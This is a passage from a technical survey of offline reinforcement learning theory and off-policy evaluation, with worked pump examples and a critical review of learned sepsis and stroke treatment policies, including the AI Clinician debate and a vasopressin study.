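Completeness is hard to justify, so Chen and Jiang asked whether realizability could replace it. They conjectured that it could not. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved them right. For every S of at least 9 and every γ between 1/2 and 1, they construct a family of decision processes with at most S states and two actions, a class of two functions, and a data distribution such that:

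- the class contains the action-value function of every policy, for every process in the family;
- the concentrability coefficient is at most 16;
- any algorithm with fewer than c·S^(1/3) samples has an expected loss of at least c′/(1−γ) on some process in the family, where c and c′ are fixed constants.

If a state consists of 100 yes-or-no sensor readings, the number of states S is about 10³⁰, and its cube root is about 10¹⁰. Collecting 10¹⁰ samples at one per second takes more than 300 years.

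The learner in this construction makes only one choice that matters:

1. At the start, action 1 leads to a state W with a known reward. Action 2 leads to one of a very large number of intermediate states, chosen at random from a subset called the planted states.
2. A planted state leads to X with probability α, and otherwise to Y. X gives a reward of 1 at every later step and Y gives 0.
3. The other intermediate states, called unplanted, lead to Z with probability β, and otherwise to Y. No policy can reach an unplanted state from the start.
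4. The reward in Z is α/β, which makes every intermediate state equally valuable. The value functions therefore give no clue about which states are planted.
5. The record samples all intermediate states equally often, without labels, and never includes the reward in Z.

The process comes in two versions. The values in the table are for γ = 0.9.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
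| α | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| β | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Recorded moves from intermediate states to X, Y and Z | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 |
| Value of action 1 | 3.04 | 3.04 |
| Value of action 2 | 2.03 | 4.05 |

Action 1 is right in version 1 and action 2 is right in version 2, but the recorded frequencies are the same in both. The record does include some steps from the start to planted states and others from intermediate states to X, Y or Z, but the learner can combine them only if the same intermediate state appears in both. With enough states, hardly any state appears twice.

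Foster and colleagues call the cause "over-coverage", meaning that the data include states no policy can reach. A learner that could interact with the system would avoid this problem, because it could try action 2 a few dozen times and count how often it ended in X. Data limited to reachable states would also make the choice easy. Logs pooled from several plants could have the same defect if some of the plants enter states that the one being controlled never does.

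The result depends on random transitions. If every action has a single outcome, realizability and full coverage are enough. Realizability is also enough under a much stronger coverage condition from Xie and Jiang (2021), which requires that P(s′|s,a)/μ(s′) never exceed C for any transition. But in a deterministic system each next state has probability 1, so each must make up at least 1/C of the data, and there can be at most C distinct next states.

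### Records that real policies produced

An obvious objection is that a real log contains only states that somebody reached. The second theorem of Foster and colleagues therefore uses data from a mixture of actual policies. For any C of at least 64, a class of two functions again contains every policy's action-value function, and the number of samples must be at least of the order of

$$\min\left\{\frac{S^{1/3}}{(\log S)^2},\; 2^{C/32},\; 2^{1/(1-\gamma)}\right\}$$

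Every recorded state is now reachable, but the data contain far too many of the states that policies rarely reach. This theorem is weaker when coverage is good. The middle term is only 4 at C = 64 but about a million at C = 640.

Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that these data are still unnatural because they come only from the first two steps of each run. They instead study how to estimate one policy's value from complete runs of a single other policy. The number of runs needed can grow exponentially with the length H of a run, even if the class contains the value function of the policy being evaluated and C grows only polynomially with H.

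Complete runs do help when the functions are linear. Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan (2025), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*, assume that every policy's action-value function is a weighted sum of d known features. Up to constants and logarithms, C³H⁷d³/ε² complete runs are then enough to find a policy within ε of optimal. This counts as efficient in the theory because the formula is polynomial and does not depend on the number of states. For C = 16, H = 100, d = 10 and ε = 1, it gives about 4 × 10²⁰ runs. A better analysis may reduce this number, but the current guarantee requires too many runs to be useful to a plant operator.

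### Linear functions and weaker coverage

In ordinary linear regression, data that vary enough in every feature are sufficient to fit a function that predicts well everywhere, but such data may not be enough for sequential decisions. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) assumes that every policy's action-value function is linear in d features and that the data cover all feature directions as evenly as possible. It shows that estimating a policy's value over H steps can still take on the order of (d/2)^H samples, which is about 10¹⁴ for ten features and 20 steps. Each step's estimate relies on the next step's, so errors can multiply on the way back to the start.

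The same difficulty affects the choice of a policy. Suppose the first action either ends the run with a reward of 0.5 or enters the hard problem. To choose well, the learner has to determine whether the hard problem is worth more than 0.5.

If rewards continue forever, even unlimited data may not be enough. Amortila, Jiang and Xie (2020) show this with two states in *A Variant of the Wang-Foster-Kakade Lower Bound for the Discounted Setting*. State A leads to state B with no reward, and B repeats forever with reward r. The single feature is γ in A and 1 in B, so it can represent the true values exactly for any r. Data containing only the step from A to B have full feature coverage but don't include r. Now suppose A has a second action that leads to a third state, C, which repeats forever with reward r′. For γ = 0.9, the two actions are worth 9r and 9r′. Data containing only the steps from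 A to B and from A to C can't show which action is better, however often those steps are repeated.

Recording B and C would solve this problem, but choosing the data well is not always enough. In *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2020), an oracle that knows every process in a family, but not which one is real, chooses the data in advance. The learner then receives the exact reward and transition probabilities for each chosen state-action pair. With γ = 0.99 and 22 features, the bound still requires more than 13 trillion different pairs. An online learner can find the best policy in the same family with only 22 one-step trials. The reward that determines the best policy lies in a tiny region of the feature space. The online learner can locate that region with its first trials and sample it with the last, whereas data chosen in advance would have to cover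 every place the region might be.

These examples all have poor coverage in the stricter sense of C, so they did not settle Chen and Jiang's conjecture. But they show that data can appear varied under a standard statistical test and still lack important information.

### What pessimism recovers

Full coverage asks for data on every policy, including terrible ones. A more modest aim is to do as well as the policies that the data do cover. Pessimism achieves this by judging each policy by the lowest value consistent with the record. Let J(π) be a policy's true value, L(π) its lowest consistent value and w(π) the width of its range of consistent values. If the learner picks the policy π̂ with the highest L, and the true values lie within their ranges, then for every policy π

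$$J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; L(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; L(\pi) \;\ge\; J(\pi) - w(\pi)$$

The range is narrow for a policy that the data cover well, so the learner does nearly as well as any such policy. This requires only single-policy coverage, meaning that the ratio in the definition of C is bounded for the one policy the learner is compared with.

If the pump log contains only slow steps, the ratio for always running slow is 1, and a pessimistic learner runs the pump slow. It earns 10 instead of the optimal 18.35, and adding more slow steps to the log will never close that gap. If each breakage has a penalty of 500, running slow is optimal and the learner loses nothing.

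A pessimistic learner can choose a more dangerous action over a safer one because it has more data on the dangerous one. In the earlier log, with 95 fast steps, 5 slow steps and no breakage, the 95% upper limit on the breakage probability is 3.1% for fast and 45% for slow. If the learner is given the rewards and the penalty of 500 but not the breakage probabilities, the lowest plausible value is −106 for always running the pump fast and −444 for always running it slow, so it chooses fast. With a very long log in the same proportions, these values approach the true ones, −27.5 for fast and 10 for slow, and the learner switches to slow. CQL with a fixed penalty weight of 1 never made that switch, because its penalty depends on each action's share of the log and not on the amount of data.

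When the function class is limited, pessimism needs further assumptions. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to this theory, gives a guarantee for linear functions that assumes both completeness and single-policy coverage. Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2022) write in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* that such results typically require either a function class that is closed under the backup of every candidate policy or a class of models that contains the true transition function.

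Instead of completeness, Zhan and colleagues assume that a second function class contains the density ratio, which is how often the target policy visits each state-action pair divided by that pair's share of the data. They also penalise policies that stray from the data. If the first class contains the right value function for this penalised problem and the second contains the right ratio, a polynomial number of samples is enough. When the data do not cover the optimal policy, a variant of the method finds a policy nearly as good as the best one they do cover.

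This is consistent with the lower bound of Foster and colleagues. In their construction, the density ratio is zero on unplanted states, so it identifies the planted ones. A class with the right ratio for every possible set of planted states would be so large that the logarithm of its size grows in proportion to S.

Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) settled an open question in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* by proving that realizability and ordinary completeness, with the maximum in the backup, are not enough under single-policy coverage. In their example, one first action leads to a branch where the recorded final action is the best one. The other leads to a branch where the best final action is one of two that the record never contains. Both branches have the same value under optimal play from then on, so the value functions do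 not identify which branch is covered.

A learner that enters the wrong branch has to guess. To avoid this, it has to either detect a small difference Δ in the immediate rewards or find repeated intermediate states, which takes at least on the order of min{√S, 1/Δ²}/ε samples. The class has only four functions, and the coverage ratio for the optimal policy is at most 2. Liu, Snyder and Wei conclude that a learner can know the value function well and still be "unable to decide which policy is safe to deploy".

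They also identify conditions that restore a guarantee. For example, completeness is enough if the best action in each state beats the others by a clear margin, or if the objective penalises departures from a reference policy. Their analysis gives the first guarantee for CQL beyond the tabular case.

The table summarises the position at the end of 2026. "Yes" means the number of samples needed is polynomial and does not grow with the number of states.

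| Function class | Data cover | Enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Every policy | Yes |
| Contains every policy's value function | Every policy | No |
| The same, with linear functions | Every policy, in complete runs | Yes |
| Contains Q* and is complete | The optimal policy | No |
| Closed under every policy's backup | One policy | Yes, compared with that policy |
| Contains the value function and density ratio of the penalised problem | That problem's optimal policy | Yes |

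Chen and colleagues note that the theory has sharp results only for relatively basic settings. Some recent work tries to avoid assuming completeness. *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) gives calibration guarantees without that assumption, although one of its bounds for a later refinement step still includes a measure of how far the function class is from being closed.

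### Why the record cannot confirm these conditions

Checking realizability directly would require Q*, which the learner is trying to find, and checking completeness would require exact backups, which depend on the transition function. Sampled targets cannot simply replace these backups because they add an error to the average squared difference, which is also why the squared mismatch is hard to minimise without a model. Chen and Jiang give this error as γ² times the variance of the next state's value, and more data does not reduce it.

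In the pump example, this extra term is large enough to give a wrong value a lower error than the correct one. If the data contain only fast steps, with failures at the true rate, and the value of a broken pump is fixed at 0, the correct value of 18.35 has an average squared difference of 2.70, while a value of 10.95 has 1.61. A learner can estimate the extra term and subtract it, but the usual method again relies on the completeness assumption, because it needs a second function class that contains the exact backups.

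Coverage has a similar problem, because the numerator of the ratio depends on which states a policy would reach. If the pump cannot break, a record of 100 fast steps without a breakage covers the always-fast policy perfectly, with a ratio of 1. If the pump breaks with probability 0.01 on each fast step, that policy eventually reaches a broken state that the record lacks, and the ratio is infinite. A pump that can break this way would still produce the same record 37% of the time.

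Engineers can sometimes justify these assumptions from outside knowledge of the transition function, such as which states a pump's design allows.

### The missing failure states

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, note that offline data can come from logging a system's normal operation without changing how anyone makes decisions. Collecting data this way is safe, but the record contains few failures if the operators are good.

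Jia and colleagues point out that a state that makes up a share μ of the data takes 1/μ samples on average to appear once. A better function class does not help unless it links that state to others.

In the plant from earlier, the pair "overpressure, valve left shut" occurs once in ten million steps. If a new policy spends 1% of its steps in that situation, the ratio is 0.01/10⁻⁷ = 100,000, so C is at least 100,000. The number of samples fitted Q-iteration needs grows in proportion to C, so it is at least 6,250 times as large as with C = 16.

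Companies that learn from one-step decisions, such as which item to recommend, often make a few of those decisions at random to keep their data useful. Doing the same with a relief valve would mean sometimes leaving it shut during overpressure.

Single-policy coverage avoids part of this problem. The data don't have to include the failure state if the policy they must cover never enters it, so a well-run plant's history can support a guarantee that the learned policy will do about as well as the plant's operators. But the guarantee applies to expected reward. If the penalty for failure is 500, a policy whose discounted failure probability is 0.002 higher than the operators' has a value only 1 lower, which is within any guarantee with a tolerance of 1. If the rewards include no penalty for failure, the guarantee doesn't limit failures.

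## Judging a policy from past data before it is used

Before a hospital lets a learned policy guide treatment, someone has to estimate how well it would work. Off-policy evaluation does this with data from another policy, in this case the clinicians' decisions. Past data cannot confirm that the conditions for the guarantees in the previous section hold, so published arguments for a learned treatment policy are usually based on off-policy estimates.

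### Reweighting recorded runs

Importance sampling averages the returns of recorded runs, with more weight on the runs that the new policy would produce more often. If run i has discounted return G_i, the weight and the estimate are

$$w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \hat V_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,G_i$$

where π is the new policy, π_b is the behaviour policy and n is the number of runs. The probability of a whole run also includes the transition probabilities, but these are the same under both policies and cancel. Importance sampling therefore needs no transition function. Its estimate is right on average if the probabilities π_b are correct and the operators sometimes take every action that the new policy takes.

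Suppose the operators ran the pump fast on a random 10% of steps, and we want to estimate the value of always running it fast. Any run with a slow step has weight 0. Among three-step runs without a breakage, about one in 1,000 is fast throughout, and its weight is 1,000. With 1,000 of these three-step runs, there is a 37% chance that none is fast throughout and the estimate is 0. If one is, the estimate is 5.42, close to the true three-step value of 5.37, but if two are, it is 10.84. Over 20 steps, only one run in 10²⁰ is fast throughout.

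Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

$$\hat V_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The estimate is now 5.42 whether one, two or three runs match. This looks much more reliable, but the estimate may still be the return of a single run. It is also biased when few runs match, although the bias disappears as more runs match.

Both versions discard evidence about failures. If the pump runs slow once and then breaks on a fast step, that run has weight 0. This discards 63% of the recorded breakages in three-step runs and 94% in 20-step runs. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) also uses a per-decision version, which weights each reward only by the ratios up to that step. The reward for the first fast step then has a weight of 10 instead of 1,000, but the weights still grow tenfold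 with each step.

The effective sample size shows how many equally weighted runs would be about as informative as the weighted ones:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If one run has all the weight, the effective sample size is 1, however many runs the data contain. Even a modest change of policy can reduce it greatly. If the new policy runs the pump fast on 20% of steps instead of 10%, the effective sample size falls by about 10% with each step of the run. After 20 steps it is 12% of the number of runs, and after 100 steps a million runs give an effective sample size of about 27.

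In a hospital, nobody knows π_b, so a second model must estimate how likely the clinicians were to choose each treatment. If it gives a recorded action a probability near zero, the weight becomes very large. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) mixes the estimated probabilities with 5% uniformly random choice. With 25 possible actions, that would limit the ratio at each step to 500. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) clips large ratios and repeats the analysis without clipping. Such limits make estimates steadier but bias them.

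### Fitting the value of a fixed policy

Fitted Q-evaluation, or FQE, learns the action values of the new policy from single transitions. It repeats a least-squares fit:

$$\hat Q_{k+1} = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \Big[\, r_i + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s_i')\,\hat Q_k(s_i',a') - f(s_i,a_i) \Big]^2$$

The sum is over n recorded transitions, and f ranges over the functions the learner can represent. Unlike Q-learning, FQE uses the action the policy would take next instead of the one with the highest estimate. It also uses fast steps from runs that include slow ones. A thousand three-step runs contain about 300 fast steps, and FQE uses all of them to estimate the value of always running fast.

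But FQE can be wrong without any visible sign, because it has the same extrapolation error as offline Q-learning when the log lacks breakages or fast steps. It can also diverge when the estimates share weights. The earlier example has a single weight w, and the estimates are 2w for fast and w for slow. If operators run the pump fast on 10% of the logged steps, each fit changes w to 1 + 1.52w. If w starts at 0, the estimate for fast is about 16,700 after 20 fits.

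A complete function class would prevent this divergence. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) removes the need for completeness by weighting each transition in the fit. The weight is the discounted frequency with which the new policy would visit that state and action, divided by the pair's share of the data. In the pump example, all the weight goes to fast steps (a broken pump has a fixed value of 0), and the estimate settles at the correct 18.35.

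If the visit frequencies use the same discount factor γ as the rewards, each exact weighted backup and fit multiplies the error by at most √γ, which is 0.949 for γ = 0.9. The final error is at most 1/(1 − √γ) times that of the best available function, with both errors weighted by the new policy's visit frequencies. This multiplier is about 19 for γ = 0.9 and 200 for γ = 0.99.

The weights must also be estimated from the data. Van der Laan and Kallus prove that the estimates converge to the right values if the data cover the policy and the learner can represent both the value function and the weights. Their proof requires a convex function class, which excludes ordinary neural networks of fixed size. The proof also does not apply to an action that the clinicians never took, because its weight would be infinite.

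### Combining the two

A doubly robust estimate starts with the value from FQE and uses importance weights to correct its errors:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \Big[\, \hat V(s_{i,0}) + \sum_t \gamma^t\, w_{i,0:t}\,\big(r_{i,t} + \gamma \hat V(s_{i,t+1}) - \hat Q(s_{i,t},a_{i,t})\big) \Big]$$

Here V̂(s) is the average of Q̂(s,a) over the new policy's actions, and w_{0:t} is the product of the ratios up to step t. If Q̂ is fitted on separate data, the estimate is right on average when either the behaviour probabilities or the fitted values are correct. If both are wrong, the estimate can be wrong on average. Large weights can still make the correction very noisy.

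This correction can miss a rare failure. Suppose FQE, trained on a log without breakages, has learned a value of 20 for always running fast. In new data, each fast step that the pump survives gives a correction of 2 + 0.9 × 20 − 20 = 0, while a breakage gives 2 − 20 = −18. If the new data contain no breakage either, every run gives an estimate of exactly 20, and the calculated standard error is zero. Resampling the runs to get a confidence interval does not help, because no resample can contain a breakage.

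### When the data omit the reason for treatment

All these methods assume that the data include everything that affected both the choice of action and the outcome. If something is missing, a problem called hidden confounding, more data make the estimate more precise but don't correct its error.

Suppose 1,000 patients have identical charts, but half are sicker in a way that clinicians see at the bedside but do not record. Treatment lowers the risk of death by ten percentage points in both groups, and clinicians give it mostly to the sicker patients.

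| | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Other patients | 100 | 10 (10%) | 400 | 80 (20%) |
| All, as charted | 500 | 210 (42%) | 500 | 140 (28%) |

The charts show 42% mortality with treatment and 28% without it. Importance sampling, FQE and the doubly robust method would all reproduce these figures. Treating everybody would actually give 30% mortality, and treating nobody 40%. Mortality under the clinicians' own decisions is 35%, so never treating would increase deaths, even though its estimated mortality is lower.

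One response is to calculate a range instead of a single number. If we assume hidden factors change the odds of treatment by at most a factor of four in either direction, the charts are compatible with 26% to 64% mortality for treating everybody and 18% to 55% for treating nobody. Each range contains the true value for its policy, but the two overlap too much to show which policy is better. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) extends this worst-case reasoning to sequences of decisions and applies it to sepsis, an extreme and often fatal response to infection. According to the paper, the clinicians whose decisions are recorded in MIMIC-III, a widely used intensive-care database, probably used information that the database lacks.

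Hidden confounding can also make a treatment look better than it is. Clinicians often stop vasopressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure, when a dying patient moves to comfort care. Intensive-care data may have no label for this decision, so a low dose appears to cause death. A policy that imitates clinicians can learn to withdraw the drugs too. In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) found that one learned policy lowered the vasopressor dose as blood lactate rose, although rising lactate is a danger sign and guidelines call for more support. They argue that FQE cannot detect this failure. The size of the problem varies between hospitals. Ren and Liao cite studies in which clinicians had withdrawn life support from between 0% and 84% of the patients who died.

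### The AI Clinician and its critics

Much of the medical debate goes back to the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. It recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors for sepsis every four hours. They trained it on 17,083 intensive-care admissions from MIMIC-III and tested it on 79,073 admissions from a second database. It sorts patients into 750 states, estimates the transition function and plans with that estimate, so it is not a deep Q-network. Its policy had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' under weighted importance sampling.

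In 2019 Russell Jeter and colleagues criticised the work. In their own analysis of 5,366 patients, weighted importance sampling usually gave a higher value to a policy of no drugs at all than to the clinicians' policy. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that this estimate excludes every patient who received a drug and so covers only the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician cannot benefit from the same bias, because it recommends more vasopressor than the clinicians gave.

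The reply explains why the no-drug policy scored well, but confirms that the estimator can prefer a dangerous policy. The higher doses make a bias towards untreated patients less likely, though they do not rule out other differences between the patients whose treatment matched the AI's advice and the rest.

Komorowski and colleagues also defended the fit of their transition function by simulating 2.5 million patients under the clinicians' policy. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data. This tests the model on the treatments clinicians usually chose, but gives much less information about the treatments the AI would choose instead.

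They pointed out that the AI avoids very rare treatments, and that in 513 of the 750 states more than 5% of the clinicians' decisions matched its choice. But the patients had an average of 14 treatment decisions each. Even if clinicians agreed with the AI half the time, only about one in 16,000 patients would receive its recommended treatment at all 14 decisions.

In January 2019, Omer Gottesman and colleagues published guidelines in *Nature Medicine* that described the general problems, including unsuitable evaluation methods and too little analysis of confounding. Several researchers who worked on the AI Clinician also co-wrote the guidelines, so the two sides agreed on much of this.

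Later work found similar problems with deep Q-networks. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* trained a double DQN variant on sepsis data and found that the learned policy could change considerably with the input features, the length of a time step, the reward and the random seed. *Position* (2024) ran more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis data. The results depended heavily on the evaluation method and the reward, and random policies sometimes beat the learned ones. *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record* (Luo, 2025) therefore recommends comparing learned policies with simple rules and supervised learning, and checking subgroups of patients separately.

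The length of a time step matters partly because events within one step lose their order. Suppose a patient's blood sugar falls at one o'clock and a nurse reduces the insulin at two. If both events are in the same four-hour step, the data pair the lower dose with the low blood sugar, as if the dose had caused it. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* measured such reversals in a diabetes simulator. It also found that CQL, IQL and plain imitation performed worse in a simple grid world when trained on data grouped into fixed time steps.

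*Deep reinforcement learning extracts the optimal sepsis treatment policy from treatment records* (2024) used 16,744 admissions for training and reported an estimated survival rate up to 10.03% higher than under the physicians. It cautions that its results, which come only from a database, may not apply directly to patients.

A policy can also be hard to transfer to a different department. In a 2025 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, Nauka and colleagues tested the AI Clinician on emergency-department data and described challenges in transferring it. Patients there are often at an earlier stage of illness, and clinicians have different habits and take different measurements, so the state definitions and the estimated transition function may not carry over.

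### Vasopressin for septic shock

A more careful study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (*JAMA*, 2025), concerns a single decision, when to add vasopressin for patients in septic shock who already receive norepinephrine, the standard vasopressor. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues used data from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals to learn a rule for deciding every hour, for up to 120 hours, whether to start the drug. They tested it on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 other hospitals.

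The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of the external patients, whereas their clinicians started it in 31%. The rule would also have started it at a lower dose of norepinephrine. Weighted importance sampling estimated the rule's average reward to be 31 points higher than the clinicians', with a 95% interval of 15 to 52. In the internal test group, the interval ran from −48 to 129. Because the rule and the clinicians often differed, relatively few treatment histories matched the rule closely. Among 2,362 patients for whom both chose vasopressin, only 14% received it in the hour the rule recommended.

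A separate regression compared deaths when treatment agreed with the rule and when it did not. It adjusted for the recorded differences between patients.

| Analysis | Odds ratio for death (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, external patients | 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91) |
| Pittsburgh hospitals, adding hospital and unit characteristics | 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01) |
| Rule learned with γ = 0.95 instead of 0.99 | 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11) |
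| Two-hour steps, or equal weights in the reward | Not statistically significant |

An odds ratio below 1 means fewer deaths when treatment agreed with the rule. The main analysis found this association, but it weakened or lost statistical significance under several reasonable changes to the analysis. Two falsification tests looked for associations that should not exist and found none. For example, agreement with the rule did not predict whether a death fell in an odd or an even hour. These results make some errors in the analysis less likely, but such tests could still miss a factor that affects both treatment and survival.

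Kalimouttou and colleagues also calculated an E-value, the smallest association that a hidden factor would need with both treatment and death to explain the result completely. For a risk ratio RR above 1, the formula is

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

For protective effects, the calculation uses 1/RR. It gave 1.46, so a hidden factor that made both agreement with the rule and death about 46% more likely could be enough. In the example with 1,000 patients, hidden severity made treatment four times as likely and death three to five times as likely. The vasopressin data did not include the source of infection or when clinicians controlled it, and both could matter.

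*ABC’S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, notes that the study set the reward at −20 for a death and +1 for a reduction in norepinephrine dose without calibrating these numbers against evidence. Small repeated rewards can add up and outweigh the penalty for a death. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of −20 that arrives after 120 hours counts for about −6 at the start, so six early dose reductions would roughly offset it.

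Kalimouttou and colleagues state that the rule would need randomised trials before bedside use. Their results make early vasopressin a plausible treatment to test, but do not show that following the rule prevents deaths.

### A gain that disappeared in a stroke registry

Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, examined how easily a standard analysis can produce an apparent gain. The task was to choose among six combinations of drugs that prevent clots or lower cholesterol, using data from 44,894 patients in a Korean stroke registry. Five families of algorithms, including CQL, BCQ and IQL, showed no positive evidence of improvement under a common reward. Rhee then evaluated CQL with several other rewards, most derived from a disability score that runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

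Importance sampling was unusable because, even with only two decision points per patient, the largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴ and the effective sample size was 93.6 patients, or 0.21% of the total. Rhee therefore relied mainly on FQE. The table gives the FQE estimate of the CQL policy's value minus the value of the physicians' policy. On this scale, one point of disability is worth 0.167.

| Reward | Estimated gain | p-value |
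|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| The same, with a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Disability minus the amount predicted at admission | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
| Disability and deterioration, each minus its prediction | +0.0025 | 0.291 |
| Disability at one year | +0.0133 | 0.001 |
| Disability at one year minus its prediction | −0.0004 | 0.843 |

The gain in the second row shrank when Rhee subtracted the outcome that a separate model predicted from each patient's condition at admission. The explanation offered is that the raw reward mostly measures how ill patients were when they arrived, and that FQE mistook part of this for a treatment effect. The row's very small p-value and approximate E-value of 18.37 make the gain look convincing, but an E-value does not test for this problem.

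In an exact calculation, subtracting a prediction fixed at admission lowers the value of every policy equally and leaves the gain unchanged, provided the state already includes everything used to make the prediction. The large changes therefore suggest errors in the fitted values, missing information in the state, or differences between the policies that CQL learned from each reward. Any of these would make the original gain unreliable. Subtracting the prediction could also remove some real benefit, up to 27% by Rhee's conservative estimate, but the gain would still be less than 3% of one disability point.

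The methods also gave different results. Under the standard three-month reward, a doubly robust estimate differed from FQE by 0.055, about eight times the apparent gain. Estimates taken directly from the Q-function used to train the policy were 5 to 131 times as large as those from FQE. Some studies still use such Q-function values as evidence. For example, *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) reports active policy improvement for a modified IQL method because the method's own Q-function gives its choices a value 0.0138 higher than the clinicians' choices. The paper also reports 86.4% agreement with clinicians near the end of treatment, but neither figure is an estimate of how many patients would survive.

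Rhee's result leaves open the possibility that learned policies could improve stroke care. Treatment in these hospitals already followed guidelines closely, and 98.3% of the recorded features did not change between the two decisions, so a sequential method had little room to help. Rhee proposes a six-step checklist that includes FQE, the effective sample size, tests for both kinds of confounding and a comparison with methods outside reinforcement learning. The checklist comes from this one registry, and nobody has yet validated it elsewhere.

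### From a hypothesis to a treatment

Defenders of this research generally do not argue that off-policy estimates justify using a policy immediately. Komorowski and colleagues describe the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that needs prospective testing. They hope such systems can narrow the wide range of current treatments to a set of reasonable choices. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* presents its CQL policy as a source of hypotheses rather than a causal treatment rule. According to the paper, CQL can reduce overestimation of rare actions but cannot remove hidden confounding.

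A good reason to do this research is that a trial can compare only three or four treatment strategies, while the number of possible rules for dose and timing is practically unlimited. Past data can help researchers choose which rules to test, and a mistake at that stage wastes research time instead of causing deaths, provided that the trial has proper safeguards.

None of the patient studies described here randomised patients to a learned treatment policy. According to the review *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation, with limited prospective use. Trials have tested reinforcement learning on less dangerous decisions. Kalimouttou and colleagues cite the 2024 REINFORCE trial, which used it to personalise messages about taking medication.

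A trial also has to test the advice together with the people who receive it. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of AI Information on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 critical care physicians six written cases and randomised how they saw AI advice. The physicians' decisions moved towards the advice, but decision quality did not change significantly. A policy with a high estimated value may therefore have little effect in practice, and bad advice can also influence decisions.

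Before such a trial, developers should freeze the policy and test it on patients from other hospitals and later years. They should report the effective sample size, compare several estimators, include simple baseline policies such as no treatment, and calculate how much hidden confounding would reverse the result. They can then run the system silently alongside normal care, so that clinicians can look for dangerous recommendations before these affect any patient. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* calls for prospective evaluation with safety-focused outcomes before such systems guide treatment.

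Only a randomised comparison with usual care removes the hidden link between a patient's condition and the choice of policy. A trial needs about 1,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 40% to 35% (an odds ratio of 0.81). A trial of that size is feasible for a common illness but gives limited information about rare harms. If none of the 1,500 patients under the learned policy suffers a particular complication, the true rate could still be as high as one in 500, by the rule of three.

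## What a known or learned transition function adds

A trial with 1,500 patients per group has a 22% chance of missing a complication that affects one patient in 1,000. If engineers know the transition function T, they can calculate the probability of a rare event without waiting for it to happen, and the calculation takes no more work for a one-in-a-billion event than for a one-in-ten event. Nobody has an accurate T for patients, but engineers have usable ones for some machines.

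### What the probabilities make it possible to calculate

With T, value iteration's contraction property gives a bound on how far the current table is from Q*, a test that a Q-learner doesn't have. If the largest change in the latest sweep was d, every entry is within γd/(1−γ) of its final value. In the 50th sweep on the pump, d is 0.0071, so the largest error is at most 0.064 (it is actually 0.058). After 34 sweeps, the possible errors are already too small to change the order of the two speeds, which proves that fast is optimal.

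T also gives the failure probability of any policy π. Let F_k(s) be the probability of a failure within k steps from state s. It is 1 in a failure state and 0 in any other state when k = 0. Otherwise

$$F_k(s) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\,F_{k-1}(s')$$

For a pump that always runs fast, the ten-step failure probability is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. Estimating this from trials to within one percentage point would take about 3,300 ten-step runs and break about 320 pumps.

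Another calculation finds the states from which some policy can avoid failure forever:

1. Start with all states that are not failures.
2. Remove every state in which each action has some chance of leading out of the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until it removes nothing.

Suppose running a pump fast for one step can overheat it, and an overheated pump can break at either speed. The first round removes the overheated state. The second round removes nothing, because a running pump can still run slow. This calculation requires only a list of the possible transitions, not their probabilities.

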